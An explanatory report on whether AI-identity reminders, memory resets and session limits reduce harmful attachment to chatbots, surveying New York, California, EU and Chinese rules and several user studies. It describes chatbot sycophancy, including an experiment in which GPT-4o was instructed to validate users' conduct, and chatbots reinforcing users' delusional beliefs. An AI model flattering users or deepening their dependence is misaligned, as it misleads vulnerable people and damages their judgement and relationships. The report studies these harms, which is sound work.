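# Do AI reminders, memory resets and conversation limits reduce harmful attachment to chatbots?

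## What harm are these measures meant to prevent, and who requires them?

AI chatbots are programs that converse in ordinary language. General assistants such as ChatGPT help with questions and work, while companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer a character to befriend, confide in or date. People turn to both kinds for comfort. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) for state legislators, cites a 2026 Pew survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots and 14% used them for companionship or emotional support. Some users find they cannot do without the chatbot, and a few have come to believe plainly false things during long conversations. Legislators and companies have responded with reminders that the chatbot is not a person, limits on what it remembers about the user, and interruptions to long conversations.

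New York was the first state to write such a safeguard into law. Since 5 November 2025, its business law has required companion apps to tell users, in speech or writing, that they are "not communicating with a human" when they open the app, and again if they are still chatting three hours later (New York State Senate, *Notifications*, 2025). Alex Bores, a member of the State Assembly, said in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that people know they are talking to an AI but slide into treating it as a human, and that the reminder "interrupts that process" of growing attached.

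An AI disclosure is any statement telling users that they are talking to an AI, and a reminder is a disclosure repeated during use, as in New York. A warning label goes further and describes a risk, usually sycophancy, which is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter users even when they are wrong. A memory reset deletes what the chatbot retains about someone, or lets it expire. Friction is a deliberate obstacle to continued use, such as a break prompt, a time limit or a cap on messages.

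### Four things that often run together

Attachment, dependence, heavy use and delusion don't always occur together, though public debate tends to treat them as one problem. A measure that reduces one may do nothing for the others.

Attachment is an emotional bond in which the user seeks the chatbot's company and feels distress at losing it. Psychologists developed the concept for bonds between people, and *Human-AI attachment*, a survey of research on intimate relationships with AI, lists the classical signs. The person turns to the attachment figure for comfort when upset (a "safe haven"), draws confidence from it to explore the world (a "secure base"), wants to be near it, and is distressed by separation. Questionnaires measure parts of this. Cosmos' *Is your chatbot your friend?* describes the Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale, which covers seeking comfort, reassurance or guidance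 from AI and was tested by its developers on 265 people. Kasturiratna and Hartanto built a longer questionnaire, the 15-item AI Attachment Scale, from five studies with 1,259 participants. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* explains that this scale separates emotional closeness from social substitution (AI contact in place of human contact) and from normative regard (the sense that the AI deserves respect or moral consideration). Social substitution is the part that should worry regulators, because a user can feel close to a chatbot and be polite to it without seeing friends any less.

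Researchers disagree about whether this is attachment in the full sense. Some researchers whose work *Human-AI attachment* reviews think the field has drifted from the classical definition and should return to it. By contrast, De Freitas, whose work Harvard D3 summarises, calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects" because they combine instant access and steady affirmation with little risk of rejection. In one study that the summary cites, Replika users rated their companion as closer than every human relationship except a family member, while users of a general assistant ranked it below their human relationships. These closeness ratings don't show whether Replika users draw confidence from the companion in the rest of their lives, which is the "secure base" test.

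Emotional dependence is a stronger condition, in which a person relies on a chatbot to manage their feelings so much that they lose control over their use or the chatbot displaces other support. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (2026) similarly reserves "dependence" for cases with impaired control or functional harm, and excludes use that is only frequent or personally important. It describes chatbot relationships as one-sided and commercially mediated, but rejects the view that this makes every attachment pathological.

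The questionnaires are less careful. A typical item asks whether the respondent has tried and failed to cut back, as in a study reported in PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use*. That study separately measured anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits or a mind to things that are not human, with items such as "I think AI is alive." The composite score in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* combines loss of control, withdrawal-like distress, relapse, conflict and continued use despite bad consequences, but also includes one-sided intimacy with the companion. Its authors warn against reading a score as a diagnosis or using it to estimate how common the problem is.

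*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* finds two faults in the scales that researchers developed themselves instead of adapting a questionnaire on social media or smartphone addiction. Some ask about symptoms of addiction, such as craving and withdrawal, and so may confuse needing a chatbot for comfort with needing it for work. Others ask about strong emotional bonds but contain no indicator of dependence. Definitions can also blur attachment and dependence, and no official diagnosis exists to settle the matter. One study covered by *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a scoping review from July 2026, defines generative AI addiction as excessive attachment combined with difficulty stopping. A high score on a scale built that way could come from someone who is fond of a chatbot, someone who cannot stop using it, or someone who is both.

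*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people can feel dependent on a chatbot without relying on it much for emotional support. It surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used general-purpose chatbots at least weekly. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent, but they did not score as dependent on existing scales. They described constant use, efficiency and handing over tasks. Feeling dependent correlated more strongly with how often people used the chatbot (0.53) than with whether they used it to manage their feelings (0.35), and the median answer to that last item among those 74 people was 2 on a five-point scale. Being unable to write an email without ChatGPT is a real problem, but reminders that ChatGPT is not human are not meant to address it.

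*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes "AI attachment dysregulation", in which a person's distress depends on the continuity of one particular companion, so a technically comparable replacement would not help. The paper presents this as a hypothesis to test, not an established syndrome. If it holds up, the danger for such users comes less from the bond than from companion disruption, meaning a platform change that alters or ends the relationship, as a memory reset might.

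Heavy use is the easiest of the four to measure, since an operator can count minutes and messages, but it is the least informative on its own. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that similar amounts of use can accompany casual enjoyment, a little extra reassurance, or a central role in keeping the person's emotions steady. A three-hour timer cannot distinguish between these kinds of use.

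A user can develop delusional beliefs without feeling any affection for the chatbot. In a delusional spiral, user and chatbot reinforce an increasingly false belief over a long exchange. A man who becomes convinced over several weeks that he and ChatGPT have overturned physics may feel nothing for ChatGPT, and may know throughout that it is software. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, do link attachment to delusion, suggesting that intensive chatbot use can work like a behavioural addiction and interact with a person's existing vulnerability to psychosis. Their paper is a viewpoint article, and they concede that evidence specific to psychosis is sparse. Most of the evidence comes from individual cases; JCOTS cites more than 50 psychological crises associated with chatbot use that The New York Times documented within a year. Psychiatrists do have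 general questionnaires for delusional thinking, such as the Peters Delusions Inventory, which psychologists wrote long before chatbots like these existed. Respondents report, for instance, whether people seem to drop hints about them, and then rate how distressing, frequent and convincing the thought is.

Evidence about causes is lacking for all four. JCOTS finds a growing body of work correlating chatbot use with emotional harm, but little that connects particular design features to harm across a population. It recommends legislation anyway, arguing that the worst cases are severe and that companies have not shown they will act unprompted. This position is defensible, but it means legislators chose the measures before anyone knew whether they worked. JCOTS itself refers to "untested policy solutions".

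### What a chatbot retains about its user

The language model behind a chatbot does not change during a conversation. It computes each reply from the text that the app supplies, and the maximum length of that text is the context window. To keep a conversation going, the app sends the earlier messages along with each new one. Once the conversation outgrows the window, the app has to drop or condense the oldest part. A new conversation starts with none of the old messages.

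Two added features make a chatbot seem to know the user from one conversation to the next. With saved memory, the app stores short notes about the user (a sister's name, a recent divorce) and inserts them into later conversations. With retrieval, the app keeps old transcripts, searches them for passages related to the new message, and inserts what it finds. The model can then follow up on last month's quarrel as a friend might.

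"Resetting the memory" can mean several things. Starting a new conversation clears the context window but not the saved notes. Deleting the notes may leave the transcripts, from which retrieval can recover the same facts. An operator can also keep the notes and transcripts but stop using them. Even with saved notes and retrieval switched off, a single conversation that runs for weeks can hold a great deal of personal history in its context window.

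*Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) lists continuity across sessions as a recurring feature in the literature on companion systems, along with names, avatars, voices, emotional mirroring and the framing of the chatbot as a friend or partner. According to the paper, researchers hypothesise that these features make a chatbot feel more like a social partner.

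### How each measure is supposed to work

Every safeguard rests on a chain of cause and effect, and it fails if any link fails.

Reminders are usually expected to correct the user's belief that there is a person on the other side, which weakens the bond and leaves the user less dependent. Bores's account seems more plausible because he assumes the user already knows there is no person. On his account, the notice brings that fact back to mind when the user has stopped acting on it. The two accounts call for different rules. One clear disclosure at the start should be enough to correct a mistaken belief, but users who stop acting on what they know need repeated notices while this is happening. Both accounts assume that the reminder itself does no harm, which some researchers dispute in the case of lonely users.

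New York's state government also presents the reminders as a way to interrupt long sessions. The governor's announcement, which Flack Broadcasting reproduces in *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*, lists them under the heading "Interrupt extended use". This is an odd purpose for them, since the statute requires a statement about the chatbot's identity and contains no suggestion that the user stop.

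Friction proper, such as a prompt or a cap, is meant to reduce reliance on the chatbot by ending sessions sooner, so that users spend the time on sleep or other people instead. This can work only if heavy use is a cause of dependence. If people chat for five hours because they are already dependent, shortening the session treats a symptom. Users must also heed the prompt and not carry on in another app.

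A memory limit is meant to reduce attachment directly. If the chatbot has less personal material to draw on, its replies should feel less like those of someone who knows the user, and the bond should grow more slowly or stay shallow. The limit is also meant to interrupt delusional spirals, because a conversation that starts without the earlier exchanges does not carry forward the false premises that the user and chatbot built up together. The argument about attachment does not cover people who are already attached and experience the limit as a loss.

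Warning labels address false beliefs rather than the user's bond with the chatbot. Someone who learns that chatbots tend to agree with their users should give less weight to that agreement, and so have less reason to hold a false belief that a chatbot has agreed with.

### The rules in force

New York's 2025 law on "AI companions" defines them as systems that simulate a sustained human-like relationship by retaining information from earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and sustaining a dialogue on personal matters, according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI legislation (*New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")*, 2025). Because the definition joins these three conditions with "and", a chatbot that retained nothing between sessions would arguably fall outside the law. This gives operators a reason to limit memory, which the drafters may not have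 intended. The law also exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, and the maker of a general assistant could try to claim this exemption. The law protects users of any age. Besides the notices, it requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to crisis services. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, and the money goes to a suicide prevention fund.

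The opening notice need not appear more than once a day, and the three-hour reminder applies only to "continuing" interactions, which the law does not define. Someone who talks to a companion for forty minutes at a time, six times a day, could therefore see only one notice that day. An earlier bill in the New York State Senate set stricter requirements for the notice, including bold capitals of at least sixteen points and a statement that the companion is "unable to feel human emotion". The enacted version still requires the notice to say that the companion is not human, but not that it cannot feel emotion, which is arguably the more relevant fact for somebody in love with a chatbot.

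California's SB 243 followed, and has applied since 1 January 2026. JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* describes it as tracking New York's requirements fairly closely, with differences in the notices and in the protection of minors. Operators must tell adults that the chatbot is AI only where a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it human. They must always tell users they know to be minors, and must remind them of this at least every three hours and tell them to take a break. JCOTS notes that several advocacy groups withdrew their support after changes made at the industry's request, including exemptions for smart speakers and video games. Injured users can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

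The European rule is the broadest and requires the least. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, applicable since 2 August 2026, requires providers of systems that interact directly with people to ensure that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. That description seems to fit most ChatGPT users. Providers must give the information by the first interaction and need not repeat it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) points out that Article 50 prescribes no particular interface. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

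Under Chinese rules in force since 15 July 2026, AI tools may not damage users' real relationships or "excessively cater to users, induce emotional dependence or addiction", as quoted in TechRadar's *‘Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful’*. The rules also restrict AI romance involving children and require safety evaluations for companion services. The draft that the regulator released for comment in December 2025 included a pop-up asking users to pause after two hours of continuous use.

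New York's second law is of a newer type, which restricts the chatbot's output rather than relying on the child to act on a notice or prompt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, identifies the version Hochul signed, and the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) gives the text. The law bans twelve categories of "unsafe" feature for users under 18. A chatbot may not suggest that it is human, alive or able to feel human emotions, imply a personal relationship with the child, offer personal opinions or emotional appeals, flatter, ask unprompted questions about feelings, or encourage secrecy.

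One of the twelve items limits memory, the only such limit in the American and European rules described here. The chatbot may not use information about the user's health, well-being or "matters personal to the user" that it acquired more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. The item does not require operators to delete this information. It seems to allow memory of impersonal information, so a tutoring bot could presumably still resume at the right chapter. The twelve-hour limit also applies within a single long conversation, so an operator could not comply just by switching off saved memory and retrieval.

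The second law also reaches further than the first because it covers any generative AI system that converses and adapts its responses. It exempts research or efficiency tools only if they cannot respond on other topics. ChatGPT can, so it is not exempt. Operators must also establish that a user is not a minor before offering the banned features, so an adult who declines the age check should get the restricted version too. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with damages and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it. In an interview for *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum observed that several categories are broad or undefined and asked where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins", which is a fair question about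 the law's ban on flattery.

| Rule | Who gets the protection | Identity | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 law | All users of AI companions | Notice at the start, repeated every three hours | No break or limit | Part of the definition only |
| California, SB 243 | Adults who might be misled; known minors | Disclosure, repeated every three hours for minors | Break reminder every three hours for minors | None |
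| EU, Article 50 | Everyone, unless the fact is obvious | Disclosure by the first interaction | None | None |
| New York, 2026 law | Minors, and adults whose age the operator has not established | Ban on posing as human | None | No personal information from earlier sessions or from over twelve hours ago |

Other states have mostly copied California. JCOTS counted 16 states with new chatbot laws by the end of July 2026. It names Connecticut, Colorado, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Oregon and Washington among those whose proposals followed California's SB 243, usually with disclosures at regular intervals, crisis protocols and enforcement by the attorney general. In September 2026, Levy reports, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed another law, which requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show what they did about them and submit to an independent audit. Attorneys general are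 also using older statutes. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their consumer protection laws.

Congress had not enacted any law on chatbots when JCOTS published its survey in August 2026. The proposal that had advanced furthest, the KIDS Act, had passed the House and would require disclosures to minors and a break reminder after three hours. The GUARD Act would bar minors from AI companions. The SAFE BOTs Act would order a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health, where such evidence is lacking, and would stop states from legislating on the same matters.

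JCOTS's own advice to Virginia differs from the common template. JCOTS favours a disclosure that stays visible throughout the conversation, and break reminders every two hours for adults as well as minors. It would also consider exempting chatbots from other duties if nobody can use them for more than three hours at a stretch, or if they keep no memory between conversations.

Companies had begun to add their own measures before the laws took effect. Character.AI announced in December 2024 that it would notify users after an hour on the platform, and strengthened its notices that the characters are not real people. It later closed open-ended chat to under-18s. OpenAI announced in August 2025 that ChatGPT would show "gentle reminders" to take a break during long sessions, which users can dismiss to keep chatting. The intervals are one hour at Character.AI, two in the Chinese draft and in Virginia's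 advice, and three in New York and California. They look like arbitrary round numbers, and none of these rules or announcements ties its interval to a measured point at which long use becomes harmful.

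## Why do people bond with a chatbot they know is not a person?

Reminders can weaken attachment only if knowing that a chatbot is software changes how people feel about it. The first chatbot gave reason to doubt that it does. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) described a program he wrote at MIT that held typed conversations in the style of a psychotherapist. It searched each sentence for a keyword, split the sentence using a template and rearranged the pieces. For example, "I am very unhappy these days" fits the template "I am BLAH", which produces "How long have you been BLAH", whatever BLAH is. If the program found no keyword, it printed a stock remark or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

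ELIZA's role as a therapist hid how little the program could do. When a patient mentions a boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a purpose in asking. Weizenbaum stressed that users supplied this assumption themselves, along with the background knowledge and insight they credited to the program. He also thought that once someone explains a program's workings in plain language, "its magic crumbles away", and he meant his paper to provide that explanation for ELIZA.

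Weizenbaum's later recollections, quoted in Bonard (2024), *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, are less confident. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* recounts that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it so she could continue in private. He concluded that brief contact with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

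That conclusion goes well beyond the anecdote. The secretary must have known that ELIZA was a program, and nothing in the story shows that she thought it understood her, since people also want privacy when they write a diary. The story also doesn't refute what Weizenbaum expected in 1966, because she could have watched him program for months without learning how ELIZA worked. It does suggest that someone can confide in a machine while knowing that it is not a person. Other early users mistook ELIZA for a human and were hard to persuade otherwise.

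### Habit, default or make-believe

Psychologists have several explanations for these bonds, and the explanations differ on what the user believes. That matters for reminders because a reminder can only correct a false belief or bring back to mind a fact the user has lost sight of.

In a 2000 review, Nass and Moon argued that people apply social rules to computers mindlessly, meaning without conscious thought. Their approach is called "computers are social actors". In its best-known experiment, people rated a computer more highly when they entered the rating on that same computer than when they gave it on paper or on a machine across the room. They were being polite to the computer, though presumably none of them thought they could hurt its feelings. People have practised the rules of conversation so often that they follow them automatically with anything that converses. Nass and Moon rejected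 anthropomorphism as an explanation for these results.

If they are right, a user who sees a reminder will agree with it and carry on as before. The reminder might make the user stop and think, but the next friendly reply would trigger the same habits, so any effect should be brief and probably weaker each time. Familiarity with chatbots may weaken these habits more than reminders do. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites recent evidence that desktop computers have become too mundane for people to treat as social actors. It is unclear whether the same will happen with chatbots, since they give far richer social cues than a 1990s desktop computer. The theory also leaves a gap for companion chatbots, because a minute of politeness is very different from a bond that lasts for months.

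In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed that anthropomorphism depends on how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind and seems to apply, how much a person wants to understand and explain a thing's behaviour, and how much the person wants company. On a common reading of this theory, people see a mind by default, starting from what they know about humans and usually adjusting too little for what they know about machines.

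Reinecke explains in *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist* why the adjustment may be so difficult. In a 1944 experiment, Heider and Simmel showed people a short film of moving shapes, and all but one viewer described the shapes as fighting, chasing or trying to escape. Language is an even stronger cue of agency than movement. Even babies who cannot yet speak treat communication as a sign that something is an agent, often more readily than they treat physical resemblance as one.

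Under this theory, reminders could have a modest effect because they add to the knowledge that corrects the default. But they do not reduce the wish for company, so they should work least well on the people who most want someone to talk to.

The line between these two theories is less sharp than Nass and Moon suggested. *Anthropomorphism of computers* notes that researchers ruled out anthropomorphism because they took it to mean "a sincere, conscious belief" that computers are human or deserve human attributions. The paper raises the question of whether anthropomorphism could also be mindless. If it can, a user might treat a chatbot as if it had feelings while sincerely denying that it has any.

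A different view is that users know what the chatbot is and play along, as people do with fiction. Readers may cry when a character dies even though they know the author made the character up. The closest research is on parasocial interaction, a term Horton and Wohl introduced in 1956 for the one-sided but emotional relationships that audiences form with performers and characters on radio and television. Hwang and colleagues, reviewing this work, note that decades of research suggest people can form such relationships while fully aware that they are not dealing with a "real" human.

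If companion users are engaging in make-believe, they hold no false belief for a reminder to correct. A reminder during a romantic conversation would be like a caption in the middle of a film saying that the people on screen are actors. It might spoil the scene and annoy the audience, but they would learn nothing from it. The comparison has limits because a chatbot, unlike a film character, responds to what the user tells it. The user can therefore get practical advice and comfort that bear on their actual life, and that part of the relationship isn't make-believe.

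### People who say it is software and love it anyway

Users' own accounts are the clearest evidence that people can know a chatbot is not a person and still become attached to it. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 of the top-ranked posts on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with more than 27,000 members. The forum's name suggests that its members know their partners are AI. One member wrote, "I know he's not 'real' but I still love him". Another said of a companion, "I know she's 'just' code", but worried in the same post about forcing her into a relationship.

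Members' posts more often described a relationship that grew unintentionally, often out of work or creative projects (10.2% of all posts), than one that began with a deliberate search (6.5%). ChatGPT was the partner in 36.7% of posts and Replika in only 1.6%, though Replika users have their own forum. People who open ChatGPT for help with a document know that it is an AI system, and a disclosure at that point would come before any bond had begun to form.

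In one post, a member describes regularly asking their companion, Wren, about its code and the probabilities behind its answers, and says those conversations are why they fell in love. The openness "only made my feelings stronger, weirdly". This is hard to reconcile with any theory that knowledge weakens the bond, or with the fiction view, which implies that discussing how the software works should disrupt the fiction. For this user, such discussions seem to have become another form of intimacy. A reminder could have the same effect if the user turned to the chatbot to discuss it.

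Other posts combine correct knowledge with a more doubtful belief. One member wrote that the companion must choose, in every interaction, between being Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, and being "Aiden", a husband "who is AI". This person knows which company's model produces the replies but still attributes an inner conflict to it. New York's notice that the user is not communicating with a human would not contradict anything in that post.

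These accounts show that such people exist, but they are weak evidence of how common such people are. Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected only the posts that members ranked highest on a forum that people join because they value these relationships. Its moderators also ban discussion of whether AI is sentient, so members who believe that their companion is conscious are not allowed to say so in their posts. An AI model sorted the posts to produce the percentages, and its results agreed only moderately with those of a second model given the same task.

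Being attached to a chatbot while knowing it is not a person can be uncomfortable. *Can't help falling in love… with a bot?* (Shekhar and Mabaso, 2026) describes an analysis of 33,696 posts and screenshots from six years of a forum for Replika users. Intimate exchanges were associated with love and sadness at the same time, as users were emotionally involved with the AI while staying aware of its limits. If that is right, many of these users already know they are talking to an AI without being reminded, and knowing it hurts them but doesn't end the relationship.

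### Three weeks with Replika

Testimony cannot show how a chatbot affects people who did not seek one out. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) tested this by recruiting 183 people through an online research platform and randomly assigning them to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle. Both groups did this for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, and 155 people finished.

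On average, Replika made no measurable difference to participants' social health, loneliness or relationships. The groups differed only in that Replika users reported more desire for company than word-game players after one and two weeks (about 1.9 against 1.5 on a five-point scale), and this difference had disappeared by day 21. Four weeks after the study ended, 14 of the 65 Replika users who answered a follow-up survey (22%) had kept using it, compared with 40 of the 65 word-game players (62%).

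This is good evidence that not everyone who tries a companion app gets hooked, but weaker evidence about the people legislators worry about, since these participants were paid to chat and had not chosen Replika themselves. Continued use is also a crude measure of attachment, since 40 people were still playing word games, presumably without being emotionally attached to them. A five-week study by Chandra and colleagues, which Guingrich and Graziano summarise, did measure attachment. People the researchers encouraged to talk to ChatGPT or a similar chatbot about personal matters for ten minutes a day grew more attached to it, but not more dependent on it.

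In the Replika trial, participants who wanted company more on day 1 later anthropomorphised Replika more (a correlation of 0.40), a pattern not visible in the averages. Loneliness on day 1 had almost no correlation with later anthropomorphism (0.03). This fits Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo's theory if what matters is the wish for company rather than loneliness itself. Guingrich and Graziano cite an experiment by Bartz, Tchalova and Fenerci titled *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism*. If the same holds for chatbots, a notice that prompts users to think of a friend might do more than one that tells them again that they are talking to software.

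Participants who anthropomorphised Replika more also reported that it had affected their social lives more (0.52). Guingrich and Graziano therefore ran a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the link between desire for company and reported social impact ran through anthropomorphism. The coefficient from desire for company to anthropomorphism was 0.54 and the one from anthropomorphism to reported social impact was 0.30, which multiply to an indirect effect of 0.16. The direct link from desire for company to social impact was 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. Anthropomorphism accounted for about 57% of the total effect of 0.29.

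The analysis cannot show that a reminder which lowered anthropomorphism would also lower the impact, because the study randomised only whether participants got Replika or word games, not how human Replika seemed to them. People who already liked AI anthropomorphised Replika more, and they may also have been more willing to report that it had helped them. Feeling that Replika had improved their friendships could also have led participants to see it as more human. The data cannot rule this out, because participants answered the questions about anthropomorphism and impact in the same surveys.

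Some people in the word-game group attributed human qualities to the games, and those who did so more also reported a greater social impact. The coefficient was 0.31, almost the same as for Replika, so the link may also partly reflect a general tendency to give high ratings.

Participants who anthropomorphised Replika more described its effect on their relationships as more helpful (a correlation of 0.71 on day 21), although their scores on a separate scale of social health were no different. If anthropomorphism causes the reported effect, reducing anthropomorphism might take away something that users experience as a benefit. Testing for a causal link requires an experiment that changes how human the chatbot seems, for instance by labelling it as AI or, as Kirk and colleagues did, by adjusting how relationship-seeking its behaviour is.

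### A chatbot with no name or face

Hwang and colleagues provide some evidence that people can bond with a chatbot even without human touches such as an avatar or backstory. They surveyed 303 users of Replika and Character.AI about their companions, then had 110 of them chat once a week for four weeks with "Study Bot", a plain interface to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model. It had no face or personality, only an instruction to act as an AI companion, listen and keep its replies short. From the second week, the researchers also gave the model the earlier conversations.

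In the first week, participants rated Study Bot much as they rated their own companions, apparently because they carried their expectations over. Study Bot's ratings dropped in the second week and then recovered. Within the month, 16 of the 22 measures, including attachment, met the study's criterion for convergence, which was a curve that bends back towards the original companion. The gap in attachment fell from 0.79 points on a seven-point scale in week two to 0.24 in week four, when it was no longer statistically significant.

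The convergence was only partial. In the fourth week, nine of the 22 measures still differed significantly, including how irreplaceable the chatbot felt and how much participants expected to miss it. Only 84 people remained by then, and those who dropped out tended to be less engaged, which would raise the average even if nobody's feelings changed. Everyone in the study already had a chatbot companion, so the results show how quickly an experienced user can warm to a new chatbot, but not whether a newcomer would do the same.

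Participants credited Study Bot with much less capacity to feel than their own companions, and this gap did not shrink (0.77 points in the first week and 0.90 in the fourth), even while attachment recovered. In the survey, the best predictor of a parasocial bond was perceived agency, meaning the capacity to do things such as remember, plan and communicate, rather than perceived feeling. A chatbot with access to earlier conversations can remember in a practical sense, and it can communicate. Beliefs like these are largely true, and a notice that the chatbot is not human does not contradict them, so it may not weaken attachment that rests on them.

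Hwang and colleagues nevertheless recommend constantly reminding users that the chatbot is not human, especially after emotionally intense conversations. They did not test this, and they acknowledge that stressing how one-sided the relationship is may weaken the intimacy users value, while obscuring it may deepen dependence.

### Who is mistaken, and about what

A user can wrongly believe that a person is typing, or that the software has a mind. Laws that require a notice that the chatbot is an AI address only the first error. That error appears to be rare among people who use companion apps, though there is no good count. The closest figure is from Pataranutaporn and colleagues, who found signs of "reality dissociation" in 4.6% of posts on the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. That category is broader than mistaking a chatbot for a human, and a forum with "AI" in its name would attract few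 people who make that mistake.

Belief in some kind of mind is much more common. Reinecke cites a study in which 67% of participants attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, though "some degree" may be very little and the participants were not specifically companion users. People with expertise can hold this belief too. Blake Lemoine, whose job at Google included testing its language model LaMDA, became convinced that it was sentient, although he knew it was a computer program. This belief may also matter more for harm. Shekhar and Mabaso describe a study of 582 posts by Replika users which found that perceived sentience shaped emotional dependence, as users began to look after the companion's apparent needs. A notice stating that the chatbot cannot feel would at least contradict what these users believe, though it might not persuade them.

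The remaining users make neither mistake and are still attached. Their posts are easy to find, but nobody has established what share of companion users they make up.

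## What changes in experiments when a chatbot is labelled as AI?

Researchers can test a disclosure by giving everyone the same chatbot and telling only some of them that it is AI. Two teams did this in 2026, and in both experiments a plain statement that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. Neither team studied people attached to a chatbot, so what the results imply for companion users depends on why the statement had so little effect.

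### A banner above a flattering chatbot

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked people to talk to a chatbot about a real conflict from their own lives. All of them had been through one of four kinds of dispute, such as excluding someone or interfering in somebody else's business. The chatbot was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". It closed the conversation after the user's eighth message.

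The researchers randomly divided the 2,610 participants into four groups. One group saw no banner. Another saw a plain disclosure, "This chatbot is AI, not human", which stayed above the chat throughout. A third saw a sycophancy warning in the same place, saying that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The last group saw that warning plus a sentence about how sycophancy harms people's relationships and well-being. Participants then rated the chatbot, how right they had been, and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising.

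Ibrahim and colleagues reported the effect of each banner as Cohen's d. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small. Before collecting data, the team registered 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter.

An effect of 0.15 standard deviations is small. If a banner lowered people's belief that they were in the right by that much, and scores in both groups followed a bell curve with the same spread, a randomly chosen user who saw the banner would have a lower score than one who did not about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the banner did nothing. The difference between the two users' scores would average 0.15, with a standard deviation of about 1.41 (the square root of 2) because both scores vary. Dividing 0.15 by 1.41 gives 0.106, and about 54%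 of a bell curve lies below the point 0.106 standard deviations above its mean.

The table gives each banner's effect relative to no banner. The last two rows, on the user's own judgement, include 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Plain disclosure | Sycophancy warning | Warning plus harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | Under 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | Under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
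| Perceived objectivity | Under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Wish to return | Under 0.08 either way | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Perceived quality of replies | Under 0.08 either way | Not significant | −0.14 |
| Feeling understood and cared for | Under 0.08 either way | At most 0.07 either way | At most 0.07 either way |
| Belief in being right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
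| Willingness to repair | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The plain disclosure had no significant effect on any outcome. The two warnings made people trust the chatbot less and feel less inclined to return to it, but they felt just as understood, validated and cared for. Feeling this way is the outcome in the table closest to a bond with the chatbot.

Ibrahim and colleagues write that warnings can reduce dependence on sycophantic AI. Their evidence is a single question about whether participants would use the model again for similar questions. That is very different from emotional dependence, since someone could decide not to consult a chatbot about their next quarrel and still need it to fall asleep.

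An effect on people's own judgement may be real even if it misses statistical significance. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore counted a banner as having no meaningful effect only if its confidence interval excluded any improvement of 0.15 or more. On willingness to repair, the plain disclosure and the longer warning meet this standard, with possible improvements of at most 0.14 and 0.09. The shorter warning does not, since its interval extends to 0.17. On belief in being right, the plain disclosure is borderline, at 0.15 after rounding. Both warnings miss the standard, so they may make people slightly less sure of themselves. The researchers set no such bound for people's ratings of the chatbot, so they can conclude only that they detected no change in trust or feeling understood with the plain disclosure.

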